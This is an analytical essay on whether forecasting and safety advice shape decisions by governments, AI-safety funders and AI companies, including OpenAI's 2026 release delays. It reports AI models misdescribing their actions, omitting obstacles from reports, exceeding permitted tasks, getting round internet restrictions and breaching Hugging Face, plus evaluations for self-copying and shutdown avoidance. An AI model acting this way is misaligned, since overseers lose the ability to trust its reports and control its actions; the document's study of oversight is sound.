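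Legislators seldom make that complaint about a body they can easily ignore, but it was partly about tone. One member objected that the Commission had not kept facts and a range of views separate from moral judgements, and that an outsider was taking over the members' role. A body with the same rights that only set out options might have annoyed them less. The American office only set out options, but its critics still accused it of bias.

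### Influence and survival

The German and Finnish evidence suggests that placing foresight inside government isn't enough for it to influence decisions. Foresight in both countries also lacked things other than a formal link, such as officials who wanted it and a clear connection to the policies they were drafting, so the evidence doesn't show that a formal link is necessary. The Office of Technology Assessment had more of these advantages and no formal link, and it probably affected some laws. This suggests that a formal link isn't necessary, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody recorded what Congress intended before it read the reports.

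Governments and parliaments can close the permanent units that advise them, a problem that temporary programmes mostly escape. George observes that when budgets are cut, a practice that has lost its relevance to users in government is often the first to go. A unit can also be at risk because it has too much influence, as in the Israeli case, where members thought the adviser was too intrusive.

The American office lasted about 23 years, while the Israeli commission, which had stronger rights, lasted only five. Two bodies in different countries can't establish that stronger rights shorten a body's life. The commission's cost may have been enough to end it, and the American office had twelve members of Congress on its board, who could speak up for it from within. If stronger rights did generally shorten a body's life, the case for formal links would be considerably weaker. Given these lifespans,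 the commission would have had to change 4.6 times as many decisions a year as the office to change the same number overall (23 ÷ 5 = 4.6).

A body established by law can still lose its funding. In 2020 the law establishing the Office of Technology Assessment was still in force, but the office had no money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits government spending for Congress, had no specific statutory authority to assess technology. At Congress's direction, it had nevertheless produced 16 technology assessments since 2002 and was planning to expand the responsible team from 49 analysts to 140. The team belonged to a much larger agency that Congress needed for other reasons, so closing it would have saved less money and drawn less attention as a cut to bureaucracy than closing a separate office. That arrangement may help a foresight unit survive, though its budget would still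 depend on the legislators it advises.

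## AI forecasters and the funding of AI safety work

Most of the forecasting institutes, prediction platforms and scenario writers that study AI are outside governments and AI companies. Parliaments don't commission their reports and ministers don't have to answer them, so their links to decisions are even weaker than those of the foresight units in German ministries. But many funders of AI safety research are receptive to forecasts, and some make their own. If advice can redirect money without a formal link, the effect should be easiest to see among these funders.

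### The dispute over forecasting grants

Marcus Abramovitch sees very little evidence that forecasts have led to better decisions. His 2026 essay *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* puts charitable spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. It compares the results with what effective altruists, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, have achieved elsewhere. Those achievements include hens that no longer live in cages, some 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, and AI bills that legislatures passed or nearly passed. He suspects that donors keep funding forecasting because it is an enjoyable game that has become part of the movement's culture. He also complains that most of the money went to platforms and software, when a funder who badly needed answers would have paid teams to work on particular questions.

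His total is a rough sum of grants from a foundation's spreadsheets. He listed the Swift Centre among the groups that had received millions, and the Centre corrected him, saying that most of its income came from clients. Another participant thought that forecasting received perhaps $10 million a year of the money meant for AI and the long-term future, and only if one counted projects such as AI 2027 and METR.

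Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of his institute's influence is confidential. He said it had informed AI companies' policies on managing more capable models, advised senior American national security officials, and informed research at government agencies in the United States and Britain. His public evidence is mostly citations in reports and newspapers, and presentations to bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for the US Congress. This evidence shows that people pay attention to the institute, but not that it changed their decisions. He conceded that the impact of forecasting research had fallen far short of what he had hoped.

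Both men have an interest in the outcome. Rosenberg disclosed that he co-founded the institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars in grants. Abramovitch presented himself as arguing against his own interest, since he was once ranked first on the prediction platform Manifold and would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He didn't mention his job at Mechanize, an AI company. In a separate discussion, he described his work there as very important for AI safety and said he spends much of his spare time on animal welfare. Animal charities might gain if donors stopped funding forecasting, though one of his critics replied that little of that money would otherwise go to them.

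Rosenberg later said that the institute shows its confidential case studies to its funders and lets them judge the value. This provides some check, but a funder that has already backed the institute has some reason to see its own grants as successful, and outsiders still can't examine the cases.

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, had planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. In February 2026 it announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of these projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including one for AI. Abramovitch welcomed the closure, but the notices give no reason for it, so it is weak evidence that the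 funder agreed with him. Forecasters will presumably now have to compete with other AI projects for money, which may push them towards more useful questions.

A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, took a position between the two. This grantmaker, also a superforecaster, thought that people were more enthusiastic about forecasting than the evidence justified, but that it was too early to call the work a failure. In the grantmaker's view, greater precision probably isn't worth funding, because no important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63 per cent than to one of 65. The grantmaker saw a better reason to fund forecasting in the way it makes an organisation ask clear questions and bring its disagreements into the open. This claim is plausible but hard to test, because those habits could improve decisions without anyone being able to trace the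 improvement to a particular forecast.

### How a tournament helped shape a call for proposals

Rosenberg's best public example began in late 2022, when his institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Subject experts and experienced forecasters debated how likely various catastrophes were. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a median estimate of 7.5 per cent for the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01 per cent.

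Yet the two groups agreed about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. Both expected the best model in 2030 to score about 87 per cent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and about 89 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. That MATH score would therefore give neither group a reason to change its mind about extinction, and more tests of this kind could not settle their dispute.

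A test is more useful if the groups predict different results. The institute found such a question in its follow-up study. The question was whether, by 2030, evaluators would conclude that leading AI models could make plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The worried group's median forecast was 28.3 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent.

Some arithmetic shows why this question is more informative. Imagine an observer who gives each group an even chance of being right about AI, and treats the two medians as the groups' predictions. After the evaluators report, the observer's confidence in the worried group should be:

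- if they find these abilities: 0.283 ÷ (0.283 + 0.01) = 97 per cent
- if they don't: 0.717 ÷ (0.717 + 0.99) = 42 per cent

A positive finding would nearly settle the matter for this observer, while a negative one would move them only slightly towards the sceptics. The groups agreed on the MATH forecast, so its outcome would leave the observer at 50 per cent.

In late 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks to test whether AI agents could carry out difficult real-world tasks, such as those that take a human expert several hours. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project. Ideally, a high score would make sceptics take the risks more seriously, and a low score would reassure people who feared an imminent catastrophe. Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million. A broader successor, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, offered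 $200,000 to $5 million per grant and accepted applications until April 2025.

Rosenberg says that the tournament "partially inspired" the first call and that his institute was told it had played a role in the call's launch and conception. Open Philanthropy's own text supports part of this, since the forecasts formed part of its published case for spending the money. Its notes cite the tournament to show that people can agree about benchmark scores while disagreeing sharply about risk, and they cite the follow-up study as "preliminary evidence" that harder, more realistic tests could change minds.

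But the funder also gives reasons in the call that don't depend on the tournament. Researchers had already criticised existing benchmarks, most of which tested chatbots on self-contained questions rather than agents on tasks. The funder had also talked informally with many AI researchers. It doesn't say what it would have done without the tournament, and it might have issued the same call with a different example in the notes.

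The institute also had direct contact with the funder. Open Philanthropy thanked the institute's Ezra Karger for comments on a draft of the call. This makes it more likely that the institute had some influence, but harder to tell whether that influence came from the published forecasts or from Karger's comments. The institute also had something to gain. The call excluded forecasting tournaments, but a companion call, now on Coefficient Giving's website, listed this tournament as an example of the kind of work the funder would support.

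The tournament probably affected how Open Philanthropy argued for the call, and it may have affected the kind of benchmark the funder asked for. No rule obliged Open Philanthropy to read the forecasts, so this counts against the claim that formal links are necessary. But the conditions were favourable, because the funder already cared about AI risk, liked forecasts and had money to give away, and the advice pointed towards more research. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a body without formal links would fare if it asked a funder to abandon a favourite programme.

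*Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objects that at least two of Open Philanthropy's grants went to professors who were developing AI agents themselves. One of these gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark. A good benchmark shows developers where their agents fail, so it could speed up the progress that worries the funder. Open Philanthropy had considered this danger and decided that the benefits were greater.

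### Commissioned forecasts and funders that make their own

The tournament was public, and a funder used it. Rosenberg says his institute has also done research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to inform its grants. Commissioning research has practical advantages because the funder chooses the question and is waiting for the answer. The research then has an interested customer, which also helped the Irish and British programmes.

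Commissions are still poor public evidence of influence. Rosenberg doesn't identify a grant that changed because of the research. Funders are most likely to commission advice when they are undecided or when they want support for a choice they have already made. The advice is unusually likely to change the decision in the first case and has almost no chance of changing it in the second, but outsiders can't tell the two cases apart.

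Funders who make their own forecasts don't need an outsider to persuade them. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving often predict the results of their own grants to test their judgement, so the person who makes the forecast also helps make the decision. One participant in the 2026 dispute gave an example from animal welfare, where research by Open Philanthropy and others into how hard it would be to produce cultured meat had plausibly led to a better use of millions of dollars. Another participant doubted whether the research had moved opinion in the right direction. If the first account is right, a forecast that cultured meat would disappoint led funders to give more money to alternatives such as campaigns against cages.

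Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar advantage because it has a research budget. Besides testing models, it funds outside research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) through its Alignment Project. Unlike the Forecasting Research Institute, it can fund work on a danger it has identified without first convincing a separate foundation.

Even so, a body that both conducts research and awards grants won't necessarily use its findings to decide what to fund. The Institute could discover that a particular safeguard fails and still fund whichever proposals its reviewers liked best. A record of its funding priorities before and after a finding would help show whether the finding had changed them. A body whose grants budget depends on ministers taking a risk seriously may also be tempted to exaggerate that risk.

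### Briefs for officials and AI 2027

In February 2026 the Swift Centre launched its competition for policy briefs with forecasts on five subjects, including AI agents, jobs and autonomous weapons. Entrants received a four-page template like those officials use to advise ministers, and had to set out a political leader's options and recommend one. The 29 entries covered topics as different as British military doctrine and India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market.

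The organiser argues that most AI safety work stops after identifying a problem and drawing attention to it. Officials must then decide whether to raise the matter with senior people, wait for instructions, draft options and make a recommendation, and an idea can get lost or distorted at each stage. A finished recommendation lets an outside group skip several of these stages. The centre planned to help the best entrants reach decision-makers. That would be useful, but the 29 drafts don't show that policy has changed. The centre also says it is advising a British minister's team on a central policy, another claim of influence that outsiders can't check.

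People who think forecasting is useful often cite AI 2027, which reached its audience by presenting its forecast as a story. In the discussion of Abramovitch's essay, a Swift Centre forecaster said that it had demonstrably affected both public debate and decisions. He thought, but wasn't certain, that the American vice president had read it, and he didn't name a decision that had changed. The vice president's attention would be impressive for a scenario with no official standing, but it wouldn't show that the scenario had influenced a decision.

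Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says in a reply to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that he is more excited about deep research that introduces new ways of thinking than about collecting quick predictions from a crowd. He also runs annual surveys in which hundreds of people predict AI's progress over the coming year. He intends these to show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations and whose predictions are most accurate, not to feed directly into important decisions. If this work changes policy, it will probably do so through conceptual use, by gradually changing how officials see AI.

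Abramovitch fears that AI 2027 will have the opposite effect. He thinks its predictions are far too aggressive, such as its claim that by June 2027 most of the human staff at the leading AI company will no longer be able to contribute usefully. He expects AI safety advocates to lose credibility when such predictions don't come true on time. Lifland shares the worry but is unsure how serious it is. He guesses that if the predictions came true in 2030 instead, many people would still give the authors some credit.

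A public mistake could hurt a forecasting body more if it has no formal link to decisions. If the Climate Change Committee published a poor forecast, ministers would still have to consult it before setting the next carbon budget. AI 2027 has only its reputation to get it a hearing.

### Accuracy as a rival explanation

Officials and funders may ignore AI forecasts simply because the forecasts aren't good enough. Some of the evidence comes from Rosenberg's own institute. He says he has been "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI benchmark scores, and that most forecasters seem to be substantially underestimating AI progress. Their record on AI's adoption and effects on society is less clear. The institute is trying to identify the best AI forecasters on its expert panel, but Rosenberg admits that its research would be much more helpful if it could already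 tell people which experts to trust.

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and Sarma and colleagues add that the way a survey frames its question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Accuracy over shorter periods may not help a funder much in deciding which forecasters to believe. Lifland cites an analysis of one of his surveys in which people who expected artificial general intelligence before 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

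Experts' poor forecasting record is a serious objection to basing a safety budget on a single predicted date. It is a weaker argument for ignoring forecasts altogether, because a funder who does so still has to guess how soon the money will be needed. It is also hardly a reason for complacency, because if experts tend to underestimate progress, a foundation that trusted them would start its safety programmes too late.

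Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a surprise attack because it is plausible and would be terrible, without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability. Similarly, a government could prepare for advanced AI to arrive soon even if it doubts that this will happen. This advice works well for contingency plans, which are fairly cheap. It is less helpful to a foundation that can afford only one of two large programmes, because the foundation has to decide which danger is more likely.

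Inaccuracy also doesn't explain very well which forecasts have influence. Governments have neglected well-calibrated forecasts on subjects other than AI, where forecasters have a record that anyone can check. The tournament was useful to Open Philanthropy because worried and sceptical people made the same predictions about benchmarks, and their agreement would have been just as useful if both groups had been wrong about the scores. AI 2027 won a large audience before anyone could know whether it was right.

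Relevance seems to matter at least as much. Rosenberg also finds that conditional forecasts often help decision-makers most, and says prediction markets have no good way of producing them. In its call for AI forecasting tools, Coefficient Giving says that a record of accuracy often isn't enough to convince decision-makers. It wanted to fund "infrastructure" that connects forecasts to decisions, meaning tools for choosing the right questions and explaining the reasoning behind the answers. None of this requires a formal link, though a duty to consult forecasters might also make decision-makers tell them which questions they need answered.

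Accuracy matters more when deciding whether influence is worth having. Let *p* be the chance that a forecast changes a decision and *a* the chance that it points the right way. Suppose that a change in the right direction gains £1 million and a change in the wrong direction loses £1 million. The expected value of the forecast, in millions of pounds, is then:

p × (a − (1 − a)) = p × (2a − 1)

If a formal link raises *p* from 10 to 30 per cent, it triples this value, whether the value is positive or negative.

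| Chance the forecast points the right way | Value without a link | Value with a link |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | £20,000 gain | £60,000 gain |
| 50 per cent | Nothing | Nothing |
| 40 per cent | £20,000 loss | £60,000 loss |

A body with a poor record should therefore not get a binding link just because people ignore it. However, missing a real catastrophe could do far more harm than paying for unnecessary precautions, so a warning could be worth acting on even if it were more likely wrong than right.

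An experiment could help to separate these explanations, but nobody in the 2026 dispute cited a completed randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions. One participant, who uses data from the Social Science Prediction Platform (which collects forecasts of research results), was planning a trial of how forecasts affect decision-making. Researchers could give forecasts to a random half of a set of similar grant committees. Keen and reluctant committees would then be about equally common in both halves, which would remove the selection problem. To test formal links, researchers would instead give every committee the same forecast and require a random half to respond to it in writing.

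## Safety advice and release decisions inside AI companies

Release decisions are a harder test of advice than funding decisions. A company that follows a safety warning may have to hold back a product its customers are waiting for, while a funder that follows a forecast usually gets to spend money on something it cares about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written rules that connect safety findings to releases. Evaluators supply most of these findings, but the rules also determine how much a forecaster inside these companies can achieve.

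### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and speed up AI research itself. Each of these abilities could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes existing dangers significantly worse and "Critical" if it opens up a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

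Staff decide in advance which scores on automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and they run those tests on every covered model before release. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different departments. The group can accept the results, ask for deeper testing by experts, or find that the model has crossed a threshold. If the model has crossed one, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards, then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

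The advisory group's formal link is weaker than this procedure suggests, because company leaders may decide without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". Leaders also appoint its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The leaders don't have to answer the group's objections, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning when it releases a major model, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

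The thresholds constrain the chief executive more than the advisers do. The chief executive can overrule the advisers on whether safeguards are good enough, but releasing a Critical model with no safeguards would break the company's policy. But whether a model has reached a threshold depends on "holistic judgment" as well as scores, so the company could judge a model to be below the threshold because it wants to release it.

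Under its new policy, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", and that safety experts disagreed about the new policy.

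A second set of rules, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and is meant to satisfy Californian and European law. It covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI can't deploy the model until it has reduced that risk. This resembles an automatic stop, except that OpenAI decides what level is acceptable. The company must write down its justification, but it needs to draw on the advisory group and outside experts only "as available and appropriate".

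### Where forecasts come in

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of these rules, listed forecasting as one of its purposes. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still gave its preparedness team the job of forecasting dangerous abilities as well as measuring them.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a forecast can bring an unfinished model under the rules early, or prompt staff to start building safeguards before tests confirm the need for them. OpenAI must also add protections during development if it expects a model to reach the Critical level. The advisory group can recommend long-term investments that it thinks future models will require. But the decision to release a finished model depends on tests of that model and its safeguards. A forecaster inside OpenAI is therefore more likely to influence preparations than to stop a launch.

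In late 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level in cybersecurity, because it expected its models to keep improving. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported the announcement on 10 December, along with plans for an advisory council of outside security specialists. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026, about two months after the public forecast. It is unclear how much foresight the forecast took, since the company may already have had early results from the model.

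### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gave its main safety adviser, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a share in the decision to proceed with a model. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff tested whether a model had reached a threshold and wrote a report. The chief executive and the officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the company could proceed. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps to choose its directors.

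In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around two kinds of document. Risk Reports assess the danger from its models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps set out its plans for future safety work. Foresight can help with the roadmaps, because a company has to guess what its later models will be able to do before it can plan protections against them.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, evaluators look for early signs that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability, so that the company has time to respond. To do this, they have to forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of tests. Once a model reaches the dangerous level, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept it before release.

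Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks leave release decisions to the companies and allow for advice from outside experts, but don't give those experts a veto.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has a stronger check on paper. Its board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. That September, Altman left the committee, which OpenAI said would become an independent body with the power to delay a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

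The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments from OpenAI. The committee would belong to the foundation and could order the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release that the company's own thresholds allowed. On safety and security questions, the business's directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Kolter would not sit on the business's board but could attend its meetings.

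Before these agreements, OpenAI could have weakened the committee by changing its own rules. Doing so now would also risk a dispute with two state governments. The committee is still not fully independent, because almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business when the agreements took effect. Directors who have approved a sales plan may be reluctant to block the product it depends on.

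OpenAI's executives may hold back some releases because they expect the committee to refuse them. But the company doesn't mention the committee in its three main announcements about GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, so those announcements provide no evidence for or against this.

### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

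OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

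OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical and said that the safeguards were now good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. A limited set of organisations got it first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It has not said when it originally meant to release the model, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

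It is also unclear who made the decision. Under the framework, the choice belonged to Altman or his delegate. The three announcements use "we" and don't give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The group might have persuaded a reluctant chief executive, or everyone might have agreed as soon as they saw the test results.

OpenAI's framework did require some of these measures. OpenAI had to have adequate safeguards before releasing a Critical model, and the framework lists restricted access as one way to provide them. The rule on development is stricter. When a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security that level requires. The framework describes safeguards and security in detail only for High models, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On 18 August the update was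 still only planned, but some training of Astra was going ahead.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because in August it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and its new security requirements could count as the missing specification. But in its May governance framework, the company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Had it done so here, the rule would have required a halt until the new standards were ready. Outsiders can't tell whether the standards were ready before each piece of work resumed. The rule gave OpenAI a strong reason to slow down but let it decide how much work to stop.

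### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not do so. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

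Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had wanted a model that would persist with hard tasks, but such a model may also carry on when it should stop and ask.

This is some of the best evidence so far of a safety finding changing a release decision. The company had set a release date but dropped the plan after its staff reported bad test results. It may also have had commercial reasons, but the explanation it gave was an embarrassing one to give the day before its annual developer conference. However, the finding came from tests of an existing model, so the case provides little evidence on whether a forecast would have had the same effect.

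The public accounts don't show who decided to scrap Astra 6.1. Jain, who explained the decision, may have made it, recommended it or only announced it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes it as "seemingly unilateral", meaning that nobody outside OpenAI appears to have forced it to act. Jackson gives the company credit but argues that a private business should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

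No published rule clearly required OpenAI to shelve the model. The three sets of thresholds in its framework don't cover deception or failure to stay within instructions. The framework requires a report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model that reaches High or Critical, and the successor to a Critical model would probably have needed one. Bad alignment results could then have led OpenAI to judge the safeguards inadequate. But the company didn't say this happened, and Jain spoke of a trade-off. Most likely, the rules made staff examine the problem, and someone then used their judgement to stop the release.

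The next version shows the weakness of an unpublished standard. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's accompanying safety document, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds similar to one of the faults in GPT-6.1. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may still have been much better than the shelved GPT-6.1. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

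The day after that release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before it reaches customers. The company said its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. OpenAI has added points at which advice could stop a model, but this wording doesn't oblige it to consult the advisers at any of them. OpenAI had also begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

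### Did the rules cause the delays?

Public incidents, especially the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the pressure that followed might explain the 2026 delays better than OpenAI's rules do. Delays caused by the rules should have begun when a model appeared to reach a threshold and applied mainly to that model, while delays caused by the breach should have begun in July and affected other models too.

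| What OpenAI did in 2026 | What came before it | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped advanced models in its research systems from running code or using online tools | The July incident | The incident |
| Paused training of its latest models for two weeks | The July incident | Mainly the incident |
| Added security and monitoring for Astra | The finding of 6 August | The rules |
| Restricted access to Astra's cyber abilities | The decision that Astra was Critical | The rules |
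| Halted training and testing of its most capable models in September | Another model in training got round its internet restrictions | The new incident |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor alignment results, a few days after that halt | Unclear |

The September halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident wasn't a direct reason to shelve that release. It may still have made the company less willing to risk releasing a model that exceeded its instructions.

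In its announcement of 18 August, OpenAI attributes the summer slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and, separately, to evidence that Astra might be Critical. The two probably reinforced each other. Another accident after July would have looked much worse, so ignoring a warning became riskier. Astra had played no part in the incident, but the framework's threshold gave staff an agreed reason to treat it differently. Without the framework, OpenAI might have repaired its test systems and released Astra on schedule.

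General pressure on the industry is less convincing as a full explanation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, yet they took different positions. This contrast is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI had just had to explain a serious incident. Future shareholders might also have pushed in either direction, since they could dislike a delayed product as much as a recklessly released one.

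By late September the causes were harder to separate. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, and a risky release that month would have made him look insincere. A costly delay at a time when no recent accident was in the news would be a fairer test of the rules. OpenAI's decision in December 2025 to plan for High models came before these incidents, but it didn't require the company to give up a release.

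### When the link failed

Rules can also fail because people don't follow them. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of their technology. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote AI 2027, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. The test took place in late 2022, before the public knew of the model. Microsoft at first denied using the model, then acknowledged that it had used it in a small test that the board had not reviewed beforehand.

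The joint board couldn't veto the test because the people running it didn't bring it to the board. A safety board therefore needs its own way of finding out what a company is about to do. Staff may also not have thought of the test as a release, because it was limited. OpenAI's later rules cover some models that only its employees use, which reduces this problem for internal work.

It can be harder to notice when a company fails to deliver resources it promised. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. This was a funding decision based on foresight, since no such systems existed. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly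 turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and said publicly that it had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

A weakness of the pledge was that it set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to keep it. Nobody outside the company had a way to check. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it promised 20 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total quadrupled, the promised amount would be only 5 per cent of the new total.

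In the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its 2023 pledge to pause the development of more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones will overtake it and the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument, and OpenAI relies on a version of it when it reserves the right to relax its safeguards in response to a rival.

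But a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company has the strongest reason to carry on. Under the new policy, Anthropic's commitment is weakest in those conditions. A forecaster who warned that Anthropic's next model could not be built safely could no longer point to a rule that required the company to stop.

Anthropic's old policy probably did some good. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with dangerous weapons. It might have added the protections anyway, but the policy had required it to prepare them in advance. With them in place, the company could go ahead with the release. A pause would have hurt it far more, and Anthropic removed the obligation to pause without ever having publicly invoked it.

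## Outside evaluators and government power over releases

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. Governments could provide that power, but so far the experts who test AI models for them mostly can't stop a release, and the officials who can are seldom required to consult those experts.

### Testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test the models that companies choose to give them. The Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for abilities that may threaten national security. President Trump has since told the government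 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

Companies can refuse to give outside evaluators access to their models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 parliamentary report that found the British institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Companies had agreed to such testing at a summit the previous November. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

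The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action if the institute has access to a model but disagrees with the company about whether it is safe. British regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block the release of one that poses unacceptable risks, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

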